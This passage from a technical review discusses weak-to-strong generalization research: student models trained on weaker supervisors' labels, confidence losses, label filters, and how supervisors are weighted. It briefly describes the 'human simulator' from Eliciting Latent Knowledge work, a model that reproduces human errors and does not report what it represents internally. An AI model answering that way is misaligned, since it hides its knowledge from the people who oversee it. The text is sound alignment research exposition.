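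They then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether the same student model was right when trained on true labels. On the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student model was able to answer after training on true labels, students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 71.9% of the time and made the same mistake as the supervisor 28.1% of the time. Some of those mistakes would have occurred without imitation, since two training runs on the same true labels also differ on hard questions.

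In the opposite case, where only the supervisor was right, the students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that the supervisor passed on knowledge the larger model lacked, and that the usual ceiling, the accuracy of the model trained on true labels, is too low. On average, that model was 11.2 points more accurate than the untrained student, and a model that combined its correct answers with the supervisor's would be 14.1 points more accurate. But if the questions have two answers, as they do in the setup the study follows, guessing would be right 50% of the time. A second model trained on true labels from a different random start might also get many of these questions right, so 42.2% isn't strong evidence of transferred knowledge without that comparison.

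Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. The similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. This is consistent with the finding that larger students share fewer of a small supervisor's mistakes, because the models compared here were similarly capable. The trend matters to anyone who hopes to replace weak supervisors with better ones, since a student can't easily correct a mistake it would have made by itself.

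### Supervisors that the student can predict

Burns and colleagues raise the objection to their own results that a future model may predict people much better than their student models predicted small models. If people supervise such a model, their judgements, including their mistakes, may be among the easiest things for it to learn. The same objection led Burns and colleagues to state the supervisor's answer in the prompt.

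They connect this to the "human simulator" from theoretical work by Paul Christiano and colleagues on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it represents internally. A model trained on human judgements could learn to answer with its own best prediction or as a human would. Both strategies fit the training labels where the human is right, but only the second fits them where the human is wrong. For a student that already represents human opinion well, human error is salient in the sense used here, even when a person would need pages to describe it.

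The results may also be too optimistic because the pretraining data contained people's correct answers to questions much like those in the tests. The labels may only have had to bring out answers that the student had already seen. Burns and colleagues checked this with DINO image models, which had been pretrained on unlabelled photographs. They trained linear probes on the DINO features, using ImageNet labels from an older classifier, AlexNet, that were 56.6% accurate. The probe on the smaller model reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the probe on the larger model reached 64.2% against 74.9%, giving PGRs of 57.8% and 41.5%. Students can therefore surpass a supervisor without having seen correct answers in pretraining. The first objection still stands, however, because AlexNet's mistakes weren't especially salient to the DINO models.

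### What the theory assumes about the supervisor

Recent theory explains how a student model can learn correct answers from a weaker supervisor, and each result depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that a good stopping point exists in a simple model of images. Each image has two patches that carry a signal about the class and one patch of noise. Some signals are easy and others are hard. The hard ones appear with either a plus or a minus sign, so they cancel out for a linear classifier. The supervisor is linear, so it can only guess the labels of images with only hard signals. When an image has one easy and one hard signal, the supervisor can label it correctly from the easy one. The student is a two-layer network that can use both kinds of signal, and it learns the hard ones from these correctly labelled images.

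Given enough data, there is a point in training when the student predicts the true class of every training image, including those the supervisor mislabelled, and has close to zero error on new images. The proof assumes that easy signals are quicker to learn than hard ones, and that images with both kinds are much more common than images with only hard signals. In a simulation with 20,000 training images and a supervisor with 85.1% accuracy, the student became almost perfect and then got worse with further training. Oh and colleagues observed this decline but didn't prove it. They suggest it happens because the mislabelled images come to dominate the gradient, as in the analysis of Liu and colleagues.

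The supervisor's mistakes in this model resemble random noise. In the simulation, 60% of the images contained a hard signal, and half of those contained nothing else. The supervisor guessed wrong on about half of these hard-only images, so about a quarter of all images with a hard signal were mislabeled, and the signal didn't indicate which ones. The proof wouldn't apply if the supervisor's guesses on the hard images were consistently biased.

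*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows for ridge regression that regularization, which penalizes large weights, can also help a student. Both models are linear with the same random inputs. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels with a penalty λ_t, and the student learns from the supervisor's outputs with its own penalty. The student can do better than the supervisor only if λ_t is below its best value, in which case the supervisor has fitted some noise. The student then needs a suitable penalty, and a further condition must hold if it has more weights than training examples.

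A simplified calculation shows why. Let the true weights have length 1, and let the supervisor's weights equal a times the true weights plus unrelated noise with total variance V. The supervisor's error is then (1 − a)² + V. Suppose the student's penalty multiplies all the supervisor's weights by a factor s, which changes the error to (1 − sa)² + s²V. With a = 0.9 and V = 0.3, the supervisor's error is 0.31, and the student's is 0.27 at s = 0.81. With a = 0.5 and V = 0.05, the supervisor's error is 0.30, and the best s would be 1.67, but a penalty can only shrink weights. The student's penalty can therefore remove noise that the supervisor has fitted, but it can't correct a bias caused by the supervisor's penalty.

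In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) include the supervisor's bias explicitly in their model. The true labels depend on a single direction v* in the input space, and the supervisor uses a somewhat different one. Pretraining finds the direction along which the data vary most, and the student starts from it. On the hard tasks they consider, a student that starts from random weights learns nothing useful from a number of examples proportional to the dimension, even with true labels. Pretraining helps if the direction it finds is close enough to v*.

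Once the student's weights w are within a certain region around v*, the average gradient g of the loss on the supervisor's labels satisfies

g · (w − v*) ≥ μ‖w − v*‖² − φ‖w − v*‖

Here μ describes how strongly the true task pulls the student towards v*, and φ is an upper limit on how much the supervisor's bias changes the gradient. If the right-hand side is positive, a small step moves the student closer to the truth. Dividing by the distance shows that this is guaranteed only while the distance exceeds φ/μ. The student therefore improves at first and then stops. More labels from the same supervisor don't help, because φ describes the supervisor's average effect rather than sampling noise. If φ/μ were 0.2, the guarantee would end about 11 degrees from the true direction.

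Yao and colleagues can prove this only for a small region around v*, from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees in their three examples, although in simulations students succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. They also tested hundreds of intermediate versions of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, and report that students started to surpass their supervisors only after enough pretraining. The formula includes the size of the bias but not its salience. Salience still matters through the condition on the starting point. If pretraining has made length the strongest direction in a set of answers, a student meant to learn their quality starts in the wrong place.

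### Rewarding the student for its own opinion

The most successful remedy that Burns and colleagues tried was the confidence loss. It replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · supervisor's probability + α · student's verdict

The verdict is 1 if the student's current probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α starts at zero and rises during the first 20% of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

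Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.2 probability of being correct, but the student classifies it as correct. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.80, whereas ordinary training would have pulled the student towards 0.2. If the student had also classified the answer as incorrect, the target would have been 0.05.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings their agreement with the supervisor was lower than their accuracy, which on yes-or-no questions means they correctly answered more than half of the questions the supervisor got wrong. The choice of stopping point also mattered less: for large gaps between supervisor and student, stopping by true accuracy instead of the supervisor's labels gained about 5 points of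 PGR, compared with 15 under ordinary training. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

The method uses the student's own predictions during the first fifth of training, so it depends on the same order of learning as small-loss selection. If the student has learned by then that long answers count as correct, its prediction for a long, wrong answer is 1. If the supervisor gives that answer a probability of 0.9, the target becomes 0.975, and the confidence loss strengthens the mistake. Consistent with this, the loss helped much less when Burns and colleagues stated the supervisor's answer in the prompt, although it still helped on some tasks.

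Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as correct, because their datasets were balanced. This could help against a simple bias. The earlier supervisor, which calls the longest 40% of prompts "correct" and labels the rest truthfully, calls 70% of all prompts "correct". A student that adds up separate contributions from truth and length would give scores of 1.6 to long true prompts, 0.6 to short true ones, 0.4 to long false ones and −0.6 to short false ones. The top half would be exactly the true prompts, so the student would label every prompt correctly despite the supervisor's bias.

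The correction depends on knowing, independently of the supervisor, that half of the prompts are true. For unbalanced tasks, Burns and colleagues recommend computing the share from the supervisor's predictions, which here would give 70% again. The correction also fails if the student has already fitted the supervisor completely, or if the bias makes the supervisor mislabel as many true prompts "incorrect" as false prompts "correct". The balancing had little effect on most datasets and a large effect on a few.

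In EleutherAI's tests on its pair of open models, the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the datasets were independent, at least 16 wins would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so on some datasets where the confidence loss did worse, the gap must have been large compared with its gains elsewhere. EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues had found little benefit for models of about these sizes, so the weak result doesn't contradict theirs.

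Two related losses were no better than cross-entropy. One used the student's probability in place of a yes-or-no verdict, and the other trained only on examples about which the student was still unsure. EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but two rounds of this didn't help consistently. A copy that imitates the first student perfectly does no worse than that student, but it repeats any mistake the first student learned. EleutherAI notes that after many rounds, the student might converge on whatever is most salient to it, even if that is unrelated to the task.

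Burns and colleagues also tried to make the intended task more salient before the student saw any labels. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without the human preferences. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even against a ceiling model with the same preparation. When they also stopped training at the best true accuracy, PGR reached between 30% and 40%. The preparation doesn't use the supervisor's labels, so errors in those labels can't influence it. But predicting text can make an answer's length or style more salient as well as its quality, and nobody has checked whose salience increases most.

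### Filtering the supervisor's labels

One way to filter out wrong labels is to drop those the supervisor is least sure of. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor labeled most confidently. This helped when the supervisor's labels were around 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. The supervisors' confidence was mostly well calibrated, meaning that labels given with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time, so the filter did remove wrong labels, but it also removed the hard examples. In a separate experiment with true labels, training on easy examples alone generally gave lower accuracy than training on the same number of examples of all difficulties.

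This result also bears on small-loss selection. On the language questions, the labels were the supervisor's probabilities rather than plain answers. A student that has learned to reproduce a probability q still has a loss of

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

which is 0.69 for q = 0.55 and 0.20 for q = 0.95. Once a student imitates its supervisor well, ranking examples by loss thus amounts to ranking them by the supervisor's confidence, with the same drawbacks. If the supervisor is biased, it may be just as confident about its mistakes, and a confidence filter would keep them.

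EleutherAI instead trained simple probes on the activations of the pretrained student, using the supervisor's labels, and removed the 10% of examples on which probe and label disagreed most. One probe used each example's 50 nearest neighbours, and another was a linear classifier. A third filter, TopoFilter, also used nearest neighbours. A restricted probe is meant to pick up whatever is most prominent in the activations and be unable to fit the supervisor's more unusual mistakes. All of these filters did poorly compared with ordinary training, though some did better on individual datasets. Replacing the supervisor's labels with the probes' predictions didn't work well either.

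EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, a filter could add little. Simple and salient errors would defeat these filters just as they would defeat small-loss selection, because the probe would learn the wrong rule first and the filter would remove the correct labels that contradict it.

The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues have an advantage here because they learn from true labels on a related dataset. If the supervisor prefers long answers there too, and the true labels show that many of those answers are bad, a trust function can learn to distrust the supervisor on long answers. This can work however simple the error is, and a simple error may even be easier to detect. But if long answers in the related dataset happen to be good, the trust function learns to trust the labels that are wrong in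 the new dataset.

True labels can also be useful after training. On a subset of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train linear probes on the student's last layer. The probes reached 72% accuracy on the original pretrained model and 78% on a model already fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the true labels easier to recover from the model's activations. Burns and colleagues compare this to a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) that models trained on biased data can give very biased answers and still represent the intended concept well. Where that holds, retraining only the last layer could repair a student that has fully learned a salient error, but this requires correct labels for examples on which the error and the truth differ.

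### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

When several supervisors are available, the usual approach is to give more weight to the more accurate ones. Li and Cai show that this can fail badly, because a student inherits only the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent.

When two supervisors make unrelated errors, the most accurate average of their labels may not be the best one for training a student. Suppose the first supervisor has an average squared error of 5.1, of which the student would inherit only 0.1, and the second has an error of 1, all of which the student would inherit. The most accurate average gives the supervisors weights of 0.16 and 0.84, and a student trained on it inherits an error of 0.16² × 0.1 + 0.84² × 1, or about 0.70. With weights of 0.91 and 0.09, the student would inherit only 0.09. The first supervisor is the much better teacher, despite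 having about five times the error, because this student filters out most of its errors as noise. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between the student's inherited errors under the two weightings can be arbitrarily large.

The method needs true labels to estimate the inherited errors, but it may not need many. With m supervisors and n true labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most v(m − 1)/n, where v bounds the average squared size of the true labels, including noise. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation. With five supervisors, v = 1 and 200 labels, the extra error is at most 0.02. The labels have to cover the cases where the supervisors go wrong, and a random sample may miss rare ones.

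The theory assumes squared loss and a student that learns linearly from fixed features, so it doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning unless the features barely change. All the experiments use synthetic data. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when the errors were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors show the same pattern.

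This approach works when the errors are simple and salient to the student, as long as the supervisors don't all make them. A supervisor that prefers long answers would get little weight, even if it is the most accurate one, because the student would inherit its bias in full. But if every supervisor makes the same error e, the weighted average of their labels also contains e, whatever the weights are, because the weights add up to one. Comparing the supervisors doesn't reveal the error either, since e cancels out of every difference between their labels. The trend that Goel and colleagues found suggests that such shared errors may become more frequent as the available supervisors improve.
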